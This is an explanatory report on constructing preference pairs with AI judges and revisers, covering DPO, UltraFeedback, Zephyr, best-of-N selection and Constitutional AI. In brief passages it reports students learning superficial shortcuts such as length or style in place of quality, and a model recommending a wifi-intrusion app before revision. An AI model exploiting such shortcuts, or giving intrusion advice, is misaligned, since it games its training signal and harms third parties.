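# Preference data from AI feedback: scoring, revising and ranking by source

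## Preference pairs and the three ways to build them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Developers address this in later training stages, together called post-training, and one of those stages uses preference pairs.

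A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). The model trained on the pairs is the student. A teacher is any model whose responses, scores or revisions go into the pairs, and sometimes the student is also a teacher. People used to label all the pairs, but models now label most of them, using three quite different methods.

### Why pairs as well as examples

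A student model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before preference training. SFT trains it to imitate given responses. Each SFT example has a prompt and one target response, with no rejected alternative, and training raises the probability of the target token by token. Preference training, as Lambert describes it, works on the response as a whole. It also provides negative information, since every pair includes a rejected response that the model is trained to move away from.

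In open-ended writing, a reference text is rarely the single best answer, according to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which documents the post-training of a recent language model. The model's developers found that preference training helped most on tasks where good and bad answers are easy to tell apart but the criteria are hard to list. It also worked well for teaching the student to keep to a requested length.

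Relative judgements are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Many people can tell which of two translations reads better without being able to write either.

"Chosen" means only that a response is better than the other response in the pair. Both may be wrong, or both may be right. Lambert holds that models can still learn from such pairs if the labels are good.

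The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on a fixed set of pairs mostly reweights behaviour that the model can already produce. On this view, a good answer that the model gives one time in twenty may become its usual answer, but the training is unlikely to teach it an answer far outside its range. Some mistakes arise only when the model continues its own half-finished text, and these may well survive if the pairs contain no such text.

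### From human labels to model labels

Human preference data is slow and expensive to collect. Lambert says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and takes about six weeks, and much of the early data is likely to be discarded. He estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, in some cases over $10, while a label from a frontier model costs less than one cent. At those prices, labeling 100,000 pairs costs at least $100,000 with people and under $1,000 with a model.

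The datasets grew accordingly. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) lists among its examples the human-labelled HH-RLHF set, with 170,000 chats, and Open-Hermes-Preferences, with about a million preferences, all from models.

*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an argument for AI feedback that would hold even if human labels were cheap. As models approach or pass human ability, ordinary annotators can no longer write responses worth imitating, and eventually they can't reliably judge which of two responses is better. Using expert annotators delays the problem but costs more.

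*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that AI feedback moves important decisions from the people who contribute data to the judging model and whoever writes its prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and model labels have the reverse. Noise tends to average out over many thousands of pairs, but bias does not, because it pushes every pair the same way. This is one reason to doubt that human labels will disappear, and Lambert reports that much of the industry still regards human data as a major technical advantage.

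### What a pair does in training

To train on pairs, one needs a link between "this response is better" and some number that an optimizer can push up or down. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a hidden score, its reward. If responses A and B have the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

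The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm (about 2.718). The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. That probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and so do rewards of 12 and 11.

The older way to use this formula has two steps. Developers first train a reward model on preference pairs to rate the quality of a response with a single number. They then use reinforcement learning to train the student to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The second step is awkward to run because the student has to keep generating text during training and several models must be kept in memory.

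Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the student on the pairs without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift. For any reward function, the best possible student under that goal has a known form:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $y$ is a response to some given prompt and $r(y)$ is its reward. The best student gives that response the probability $p^*(y)$. The reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student as it stood after SFT, gives it the probability $q(y)$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

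$$r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log p^*(y) - \log q(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$$

The awkward term, the one with $Z$, depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_c - g_r)\big), \qquad g_c = \log \frac{p(y_c)}{q(y_c)}, \qquad g_r = \log \frac{p(y_r)}{q(y_r)}$$

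The current student assigns probability $p(y_c)$ to the chosen response $y_c$ and $p(y_r)$ to the rejected response $y_r$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. $g_c$ and $g_r$ measure how much higher each response's log-probability is under the student than under the reference model. Training adjusts the student's parameters to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

At the start of training, for example, the student and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the chosen response's log-probability is 5 higher than under the reference model and the rejected response's is 8 lower, the scaled margin is $0.1 \times (5 - (-8)) = 1.3$. Since $\sigma(1.3)$ is about 0.786, the loss has fallen to 0.241.

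A gain of 5 in log-probability makes the chosen response about 148 times as probable. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in a 200-token response, each token becomes about 2.5 per cent more probable on average.

The update shrinks as the student learns to rank a pair correctly. The gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.21 in the worked case. If the student had reversed the order, with a margin of −1.3, the weight would be 0.79. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the student could degenerate.

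The loss can also fall when the chosen response becomes less probable, because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes. If the chosen response had lost 2 and the rejected one had lost 15, the margin would again be 1.3 and the loss again 0.241. Lambert reports that in practice both responses often become less probable, the rejected one more so. The lost probability moves to other responses, possibly ones that appear in no pair. Researchers have proposed fixes, but it remains unclear how much harm the effect does.

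When building pairs, it matters that this loss takes only two texts and their order as input. It ignores the reason for the order and the quality gap, meaning how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. A pair that scored 9 against 2 therefore counts the same as a pair that scored 9 against 8. Any regular difference between chosen and rejected responses will also help lower the loss, whether or not it has to do with quality. If the chosen responses are usually longer, for example, the student can lower the loss by writing more. A superficial difference that the student learns in place of quality is called a shortcut.

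### Three ways to settle the order

Because the loss accepts any order, the result of training depends on where the order comes from. In section 4.2.2 of their June 2024 survey, Cao and colleagues sort existing methods by how each constructs its "partial order signals". For a pair, this signal is the mark that puts one response above the other. They discuss these methods in the setting of distillation, in which a stronger model supplies the data for training a weaker one. Their three groups are score-based, refine-based and source-based. This report calls the second group refinement-based.

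Take an invented prompt: "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?"

In score-based construction, the student might write one answer recommending six minutes followed by cold water and another recommending ten to twelve minutes. A judge, which is a teacher that scores or compares responses, gives the first a 9 and the second a 2, so the six-minute answer becomes the chosen response. The best-known dataset of this kind is UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 supplied the scores.

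Refinement-based construction can start from a single bad answer. Suppose the student writes that a soft-boiled egg takes "ten to twelve minutes". A reviser, which is a teacher that rewrites a response to improve it, changes the time to about six minutes because ten to twelve gives a hard yolk. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one, with no need for a score.

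In source-based construction, the prompt goes to a large model and a small one. The large model might answer "six to seven minutes" and the small one "twenty minutes, until soft". The large model's answer becomes the chosen response regardless of what either model wrote. According to Lambert, two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs of this type, with chosen responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected responses from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. The two sources can also be one model under two prompts, such as one with an instruction to be careful and one without. Cao and colleagues present source-based methods partly as a remedy for relying on a single model's preferences, which may lack diversity and amplify bias.

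| Construction | What sets the order | What must hold for the order to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | A judge's scores or comparison | The judge can recognize the better answer |
| Refinement-based | One response is a revision of the other | The reviser improves the text and does not merely change it |
| Source-based | The model, prompt or dataset behind each response | The better source gave the better answer this time |

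### Where the division is loose

The boundaries between the categories are unclear, even within the survey. Cao and colleagues classify OpenChat as source-based because it treats the dataset a response came from as a coarse reward label. Such a label can set each example's weight in training without a second response for comparison. Source-based construction therefore has to include methods that weight examples as well as methods that pair them.

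More oddly, the survey lists UltraInteract among the refinement methods, even though UltraInteract builds a tree of attempts at a problem and pairs correct steps with incorrect ones, so the order comes from correctness. Section 5.1.3 of the survey puts CycleAlign and ALMoST under the ranking of multiple responses, after classing both as source-based a few pages earlier. It also gives a separate heading to methods that generate the better and the worse response under different prompts, although these are source-based by the survey's own criterion. The division still holds, but its criterion is a better guide than the list of names under each heading.

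Real pipelines also combine these methods. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a set of more than 100,000 preference pairs. For writing tasks, the team used its own reward model as the judge to score sampled responses. People built and annotated the pairs for instruction constraints by hand. For safety, the team first considered using human-written refusals as the chosen responses, then settled on refusals that the student wrote under a special system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's request. The prompt determines the order in those safety pairs, so the training set contains score-based, source-based and human-made pairs. A single pair can also combine two methods, if a reviser rewrites a response and a judge then discards rewrites that are no better.

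This division doesn't specify where the responses came from. On-policy responses are sampled from the student itself, and off-policy responses come from elsewhere. Gao and colleagues apply this distinction strictly, so responses that the student wrote before training become off-policy once its parameters change. Lambert describes a looser usage, common for preference data, in which on-policy responses include those from the current family of models. The looser sense is the practical one for pairs that developers collect in advance. A judge can score either kind of response, so a score-based pair can contain on-policy or off-policy text.

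*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey in the Findings of the ACL conference, splits the pipeline into response synthesis (how candidates are produced), preference evaluation (how they are scored) and preference instantiation (whether training uses the scores singly, in pairs or in larger groups). In Song's notation, a strategy $S$ produces the responses $y$ for a prompt $x$, and an evaluator $E$ then assigns signals $s$ that depend on $x$ and $y$.

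Score-based construction fits this scheme better than the other two methods do. Revision produces a new response and determines the ranking in the same step. Song has to place Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of critique and revision against written principles, under evaluation even though its revisions are new responses. Source-based construction ranks responses by their origin, so the evaluator need not read them. The older three-way division is therefore more useful for asking why one response ranks above another, and Song's for asking what the student gets to see.

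The newer survey reveals a weakness that the older one obscures. Song argues that if two candidates are nearly the same, even a perfect evaluator can't find a useful difference between them. Score-based construction has this problem whenever a student's samples resemble one another. Using a reviser or a deliberately weak second source makes the two responses differ from the start, though not necessarily in quality.

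## Scoring and ranking responses with a judge model

Developers build preference data from scores in five steps. They choose prompts, collect several responses to each, have a judge model score the responses, turn the scores into pairs, and drop the pairs that look unhelpful. Any of these steps can spoil the data, and even good scores can yield poor pairs.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) carried out the first three steps at a larger scale than any previous open project. Much later work uses their dataset or copies their method.

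### Building UltraFeedback

Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They took 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. The rest were a range of standard language tasks from the FLAN collection and every prompt in the training sets of TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit false answers, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises.

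UltraFeedback includes questions from TruthfulQA, which is also a benchmark, so any model trained on the dataset has been trained on some of the benchmark's questions. In a Hugging Face forum post, *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert warned that this overlap probably inflates such models' scores on the benchmark.

The team assembled 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B, and randomly picked four to respond to each prompt. They deliberately included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that much the same writing style would appear at different levels of quality. If each style came from only one model, style would predict quality, and a model trained on the data could learn style as a shortcut. Each model also received a randomly drawn principle in its system prompt, which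 varied the responses further.

GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored all four responses to a prompt together, using a written description of what each score means, and gave a reason for each score. In a separate pass, it assessed each response alone, writing a critique with advice for improvement and giving an overall score out of 10. This produced more than a million aspect scores and 255,864 critiques.

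Every response therefore has two measures of quality, the mean of its four aspect scores and the overall score that came with the critique. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on each measure, adding the same human-labelled data to both, and tested the models on four sets of human preferences. The model trained on aspect scores averaged 71.0 per cent accuracy, and the one trained on overall scores averaged 69.9 per cent. Most of the difference came from WebGPT, the only test set that neither model had trained on, where the figures were 65.2 and 62.0 per cent. Cui and colleagues suggest that the aspect scores did better because scoring each aspect separately is more precise and because seeing four responses together keeps the judge's standard consistent. The experiment changed both at once, so its results can't separate the two effects.

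They also checked GPT-4 against people. Three students compared the responses in 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets. Ties were allowed, so random answers would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7 per cent of the time on average, while any two students agreed with each other 55 to 58 per cent of the time. Matching the students' agreement with each other is a rather low bar, because they often disagreed. GPT-4 agreed with their majority vote more often, 68.6 per cent of the time.

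The exception was reasoning tasks, where GPT-4 called fewer ties than the students did and more losses for the model that Cui and colleagues had trained. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the resulting tally was close to the students'.

CodeUltraFeedback applies the method to programming prompts. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 with a version that adds the model's own responses to the pool the judge scores.

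### One response, two responses or a list

GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback responses four at a time, but a judge can also score one response at a time, compare two, or rank a list. These methods differ a good deal in how many tokens they use. The table below assumes four responses and uses UltraFeedback's average lengths of 185 tokens for a prompt and 305 for a response. It leaves out the judge's instructions and output.

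| Judge's task | Calls | Tokens the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 4 | 1,960 |
| Compare every pair, in both orders | 12 | 9,540 |
| Rank the whole list once | 1 | 1,405 |

The gap in the number of judge calls widens with more responses. Eight responses need 8 calls if the judge scores each one singly and 56 if it compares every pair in both orders. A developer who only wants the best of four can run a knockout with three comparisons, or six in both orders, but learns little about how the losers rank.

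The comparisons run in both orders because judges tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt. Averaging the two results cancels much of this bias, and a pair with conflicting verdicts is best treated as a tie. A list of four responses has 24 possible orders, too many to run for every prompt, so the practical remedy is to shuffle the list. Scoring responses one at a time avoids the problem because the judge never sees two together.

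Single scores can produce ties. On a scale of 1 to 5, four decent responses may well all get a 4. Averaging scores for four aspects makes ties less likely, because the mean can take 17 values rather than five. A forced ranking prevents ties, but it imposes an order even on responses that are equally good.

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these tasks gives better training pairs. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored the same responses under six different prompts, and each set of scores was turned into pairs for training the same 8-billion-parameter student with DPO. The student averaged 34.0 across five benchmarks before this training. It reached 43.5 when the judge scored each response alone with minimal instructions, and 41.5 when the judge scored responses two at a time, in both orders, and the results were averaged. Asking the judge for explanations made little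 difference. Adding detailed guidelines for each task lowered the average to 40.3.

Averaging the scores from five samples of the judge was also worse, by 1.9 points, than taking its single most likely answer. The setup that needed the least compute therefore did best in every comparison. These choices made a moderate difference, though, since even the worst of the six prompts produced two thirds of the best one's improvement.

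This is in tension with UltraFeedback, where detailed rubrics and joint scoring seemed to help. Cui and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy on human preferences, whereas He and colleagues measured a student model's performance after DPO. He and colleagues' later experiment is therefore more direct evidence about how to build DPO pairs, and it also varied the judge's prompt in smaller steps. Neither experiment tested having the judge simply rank a list of responses.

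### Turning scores into pairs

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, made one pair from each UltraFeedback prompt, although DPO could use all six pairs that the four responses allow. They took the response with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They used a random response rather than the worst one because it gave more varied pairs and made the student's task harder.

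Suppose the four responses to a prompt have mean scores of 4.5, 4.25, 3.25 and 2.5. The chosen response is the same under all the common rules, but the margin, the judge's estimate of the quality gap, varies widely.

| Rule | Score of the rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Best against random | 4.25, 3.25 or 2.5 | 0.25, 1.25 or 2.0 (average 1.17) |
| Best against second | 4.25 | 0.25 |

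Each mean comes from four aspect scores, so a margin of 0.25 amounts to one point on one aspect. If GPT-4 scored the best response's honesty one point too high, the two responses are tied. The best and worst responses differ by eight points in total, so a few scoring errors won't reverse their order, but that pair may already be easy for the student model. Zephyr's rule mixes the three cases, and DPO gives them the same weight.

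Tunstall and colleagues built Zephyr by training Mistral 7B with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues, then with DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 had also supplied the scores used to train Zephyr, so some of Zephyr's lead may come from matching GPT-4's preferences. Zephyr did much worse than the proprietary models in mathematics and coding.

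When Tunstall and colleagues skipped SFT and ran DPO directly on the pretrained model, it learned nothing useful from the pairs.

### Errors in UltraFeedback's scores

Argilla, a data-annotation company, found a serious fault in the scores while preparing to train its own model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe. Its staff sorted the chosen responses by score and found some bad ones at the top of the list. When they compared the scores with the written critiques, they found many responses with a highly negative critique and an overall score of 10, the maximum. They soon had hundreds of examples and narrowed the suspect cases down to about 2,000. The fault was easy to confirm because they had critiques to check the scores against.

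Two thousand responses are under 1 per cent of UltraFeedback's total, but the pairing rule increases their effect. A response with a false 10 beats or ties with every other response to its prompt, so it very often becomes the chosen response. If the 2,000 cases fall under different prompts, they could affect about 3 per cent of the pairs, and in those pairs the student would learn to imitate a bad answer.

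To correct this, Argilla ignored the overall scores and used the mean of the four aspect scores, which changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts. Two thousand errors can't account for that many changes, so most of the changes must come from ties at the top, or from GPT-4 giving the same response quite different marks in its two passes.

Despite these changes, Notus performed much like Zephyr. It scored 91.4 per cent to Zephyr's 90.6 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of win rates against an older OpenAI model, and 7.30 to Zephyr's 7.34 on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval difference is smaller than the error of about one point on Zephyr's own score. For many prompts, the top responses seem to have been so close in quality that it made little difference which was chosen.

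Tunstall and colleagues say they used the mean score to build Zephyr's preference pairs, but Argilla says the pairs came from the overall critique score. Argilla had examined the released training set, so its account is probably right.

Using the mean doesn't remove every error. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, looked for the remaining ones by measuring how similar each response was to a reference answer from GPT-4o, then flagging prompts where similarity and UltraFeedback scores disagreed. One flagged prompt is a short-answer question about who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*. The response that gave exactly the reference answer, LaVern Baker, scored 2.75, while one that named Cher and then added an unrelated question about a poem scored 3.25. Under Zephyr's rule, the Cher response becomes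 the chosen one, and the correct answer has a one in three chance of becoming the rejected one.

It is less clear that relabelling such cases helps. Lee and colleagues trained on the 1 per cent of prompts with the worst disagreement, once with the original order and once with an order based on similarity. The new order raised the MT-Bench win rate from 25.6 to 28.8 per cent under DPO, but lowered it from 30.9 to 28.1 per cent under SimPO, a related method that uses no reference model.

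Another criticism is that a single label hides a choice between values. In *Helpful or Safe?* (2026), three independent scorers re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the original order 73.0 and 74.6 per cent of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed 45.2 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. This is some evidence that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. However, Cui and colleagues had not deliberately included safety conversations in UltraFeedback, so for many of these pairs a safety score may have had little to do with the answer's merits.

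### Choosing which pairs to keep

He and colleagues ran the most careful tests of pair selection. For each prompt they collected eight responses, four from the student and four from other models, and their judge scored each one from 0 to 9. They then trained the student on sets of equal size that differed in one property.

Pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than pairs with a margin of 1, and 5.4 points higher than pairs with a margin of 4 or more. He and colleagues reason that a margin of 1 often reflects noise in the judge's scores, while a very large margin makes the comparison too easy and encourages overfitting.

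The quality of the chosen response mattered even more. With the same spread of margins, training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. A 9 paired with a 7 is therefore much more useful than a 3 paired with a 1, probably because it contrasts two competent answers rather than teaching the student to prefer a bad answer to a worse one.

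Prompts can also be selected by score. He et al. took five responses to each prompt from different models and computed the variance of their scores. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 worked best. They did 2.2 points better than prompts that two large models had both given top marks for quality.

The findings on variance and margins overlap. If two of five scores are 4 apart, the variance is at least 1.6, its value when the other three lie exactly halfway between them. A variance limit of 1.5 therefore excludes every margin of 4 or more among those five responses, so some of the benefit of low-variance prompts may come from avoiding large margins.

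Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with UltraFeedback. They kept the third of the prompts that combined low variance with a high average score. Training Llama-3-8B with SimPO on this third gave a 25.2 per cent win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 17.5 for the full dataset and 4.9 for a random third. Selecting only for quality gave 4.8, and selecting only for low variance gave 6.3, so neither criterion worked alone. With DPO, the selected third gave 17.7 per cent and the full dataset 18.2, so selection reduced the amount of data needed but did not raise the win rate.

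He and colleagues also found that pairs should mix on-policy and off-policy responses. Pairing one response from the student with responses from other models scored 1.4 points higher than using only the other models' responses, and 2.6 points higher than using only the student's. But the average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9 when the better response always came from another model and the worse one always came from the student. The student had averaged 16.9 before any preference training, so these pairs did slight harm, even though the judge had scored the preferred response higher in every pair. With the sources reversed, the average was 23.4. He and colleagues suspect that the student learns a shortcut, because its responses share a style and always fall on the same side of the pair. When they are always the worse responses, DPO also keeps lowering the probability of the student's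 own style.

In a final test, they added the rules one at a time, always using 14,000 pairs, and the average rose from 40.4 to 45.7. Scoring each response separately added 1.8 points, requiring the chosen response to have a high score added 1.4, and using low-variance prompts added 1.1. Moderate margins and mixed sources added about half a point each.

Developers use looser thresholds in practice. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs for a family of open Japanese models by sampling four responses to each prompt from the student and having the open model gpt-oss-120b score them from 1 to 10. They used gpt-oss-120b because their licensing rules excluded GPT, Claude and Llama models from data construction. They paired the best response with the worst, and kept the pair if the best scored above 6 and the margin was at least 2. For safety prompts, which were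 scored from 1 to 5, the best had to score above 3 and the margin had to be at least 1.

When several responses tied for the top score, the researchers picked one at random as the chosen response. When several tied for the bottom score, they kept up to two as rejected responses, in separate pairs. They dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to use length as a shortcut. This left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller of their two models.

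The rules lead to different choices in the worked example. Stretching UltraFeedback's 1-to-5 scale to span nine points, like the other two scales, turns the margins of 0.25, 1.25 and 2.0 into about 0.6, 2.8 and 4.5. Results from He and colleagues favour the middle pair, 4.5 against 3.25, while the LLM-jp-4 rule selects the widest, 4.5 against 2.5, because it sets no upper limit on the margin. The conversion is rough because judges use their scales differently. A wide margin may also do less harm when both responses come from the student, because the rejected response doesn't stand out by its style.

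Sampling only from the student can leave few usable preference pairs, as the LLM-jp-4 data shows. On a set of Japanese mathematics problems, 2,251 pairs remained after filtering when the smaller model answered with little reasoning, but only 478 when it reasoned at length. The longer reasoning probably led all four attempts to the same result more often, leaving no score margin from which to form a pair.

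### What a reward model learns from the best of N

Zephyr and LLM-jp-4 both use best-of-N recipes, in which a judge picks the best of N responses and the rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the rest. The best of sixteen responses usually beats the best of four, but *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this is only part of what determines whether a larger N is better.

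They assume a judge that always ranks correctly and ask what reward a model learns from such pairs under the Bradley-Terry formula. The exact answer is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same source rather than one of the other N − 1. The learned reward of a response $y$ is then

$$r(y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + c$$

$P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that a single draw gives $y$, $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is the best of N draws, and $c$ depends only on the prompt. Let $u$ be the share of all draws that are worse than $y$. For $y$ to win, the other N − 1 draws must all be worse, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. As long as no single response is very likely, the formula becomes

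$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log u + c'$$

where $c'$ is another constant. Take two responses, one better than 90 per cent of draws and the other better than 60 per cent. With N = 4, their rewards differ by $3 \log(0.9/0.6)$, or about 1.2, so the reward model would give the first a 77 per cent chance of being preferred. With N = 16 the difference is about 6.1 and the chance is 99.8 per cent.

The reward orders the responses correctly, but its size reflects only their rank. A response that is far better than the one ranked just below it gets no more credit than one that is barely better. The reward also depends on the pool, because adding weak models raises $u$ for every decent answer. Pukdee and colleagues advise developers who want a reward model to separate good answers from excellent ones to sample plenty of answers in that range, because the learned difference between two responses grows with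 the share of draws that fall between them.

A larger N widens the margins, which makes each pair more informative. It also concentrates the chosen responses at the top of the score range, so the pairs provide little information about how middling responses compare with each other. With the best-against-worst rule and N = 4, two of every four responses never appear in a pair. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when generating responses is the bottleneck.

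The best response also improves more slowly as N grows. When Cui and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of N answers from a 13-billion-parameter model, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 76.5 per cent with one answer to 84.6 per cent with two, but only to 91.5 per cent with sixteen.

Real best-of-N pairs don't quite fit the formula. Within one set of N, the chosen response is always the better one, so a reward model can keep lowering its loss by enlarging the differences in reward without limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rewards have a fixed bound, the result approaches the formula as N grows. When the rejected response is picked at random, the bound on the error shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/(N − 1), and at N = 4 the formula is only a guide. The formula also assumes a perfect judge. An imperfect judge that picks from more candidates has more chances to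 pick one it overrates, as happened on a small scale with the false 10s in UltraFeedback.

### How strong the judge has to be

Developers often use the strongest judge they can. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested whether this is necessary. Their weakest judge was OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters. They trained it with SFT and DPO on half of a set of human-labelled conversations, then used it to label the other half. Because DPO links a model's probabilities to rewards, they scored each response by how much more probable it had become during the judge's DPO training, and marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen.

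They trained a student with 1.3 billion parameters on these labels and rated its answers with a large separate reward model. The student averaged 4.84 with these labels, compared with 4.63 with the original human labels, 4.91 with labels from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 4.52 with labels from GPT-4. The tiny judge also matched or beat the human labels for larger students, for three other model families, and on a summarization task. In GPT-4's own comparisons, students trained on its labels won about as often as students trained on human ones.

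Training on tens of thousands of human labels for the same kind of conversation made up for OPT-125M's small size, while GPT-4 worked from a prompt alone. A small model without such training may not judge as well. A judge trained on only one sixteenth of the dataset still led to a student score of 4.31, compared with 4.37 with human labels.

One of Tao and Li's own checks suggests that their test is not very sensitive to label quality. OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels only 60.6 per cent of the time. Tao and Li trained a student using only the OPT-125M labels that contradicted the human ones, and it still scored 4.01, up from about 2.2 before any fine-tuning. Some of that rise must come from SFT, because the student first learned to imitate the responses marked as chosen, and either response in a pair is better than what a model writes before fine-tuning. The choice of judge can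 therefore account for only a small part of the total gain.

The responses in the disputed pairs were also close in quality. The separate reward model sided with OPT-125M against the human label in 44.3 per cent of these pairs. Pairs that are hard for a very small judge are often hard for a very large one too. Tao and Li had GPT-4 judge 100 disputed pairs and 100 pairs where OPT-125M agreed with the human label, ten times each, and counted how often it gave its majority answer. It did so 66 per cent of the time on the disputed pairs and 84 per cent on the others, where 50 per cent would be an even split.

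Other evidence suggests that a judge's general strength poorly predicts the quality of the preference pairs it produces. He and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with a specialized reward model that then topped RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better response. The reward model scored 94.3 on that test and Llama scored 84.0, yet the student trained on Llama's scores did 1.4 points better than the one trained on the reward model's. He and colleagues also cite the Tülu 3 work as finding little difference between prompted judges.

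Most of these comparisons concern ordinary conversation, where a fluent and relevant answer is usually a good one. In mathematics and code, a judge that can't solve the problem may prefer a well-written wrong answer. Cui and colleagues found in their check that GPT-4 misjudged some reasoning tasks, which is a small example of this problem. A judge with 125 million parameters would very likely do worse.

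## Revising a response to make the better half of a pair

A judge can only choose among the responses it receives, so if all of them are poor, the least bad one becomes the chosen response. Refinement-based construction avoids this by having a reviser write the better response.

Much of this work takes its revision step from Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, but Constitutional AI never pairs a revision with the original response.

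### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. They started with a model that had been trained only for helpfulness, using human feedback, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful or illegal in its answer, and it writes that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be a crime. When they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises the user against the plan.

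A revision has the same form as the original answer, so it can be revised again. Bai and colleagues had the model revise its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from the 16 that make up the written "constitution". Using more principles made the revisions more varied but did not raise their harmlessness scores.

They then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers. This stage used no preference pairs.

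The preference labels in Constitutional AI came from its second stage. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The comparisons do not include the first-stage originals and revisions, so the AI-labelled pairs are score-based.

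These labels were probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that the first response is less harmful. Bai and colleagues found that probabilities worked much better than recording only which response was preferred. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning first, it became almost certain of nearly every judgement, and limiting its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent gave better results. A pair made from an original and its revision has no such probability, so the revision is always labelled the better response unless someone adds a judge.

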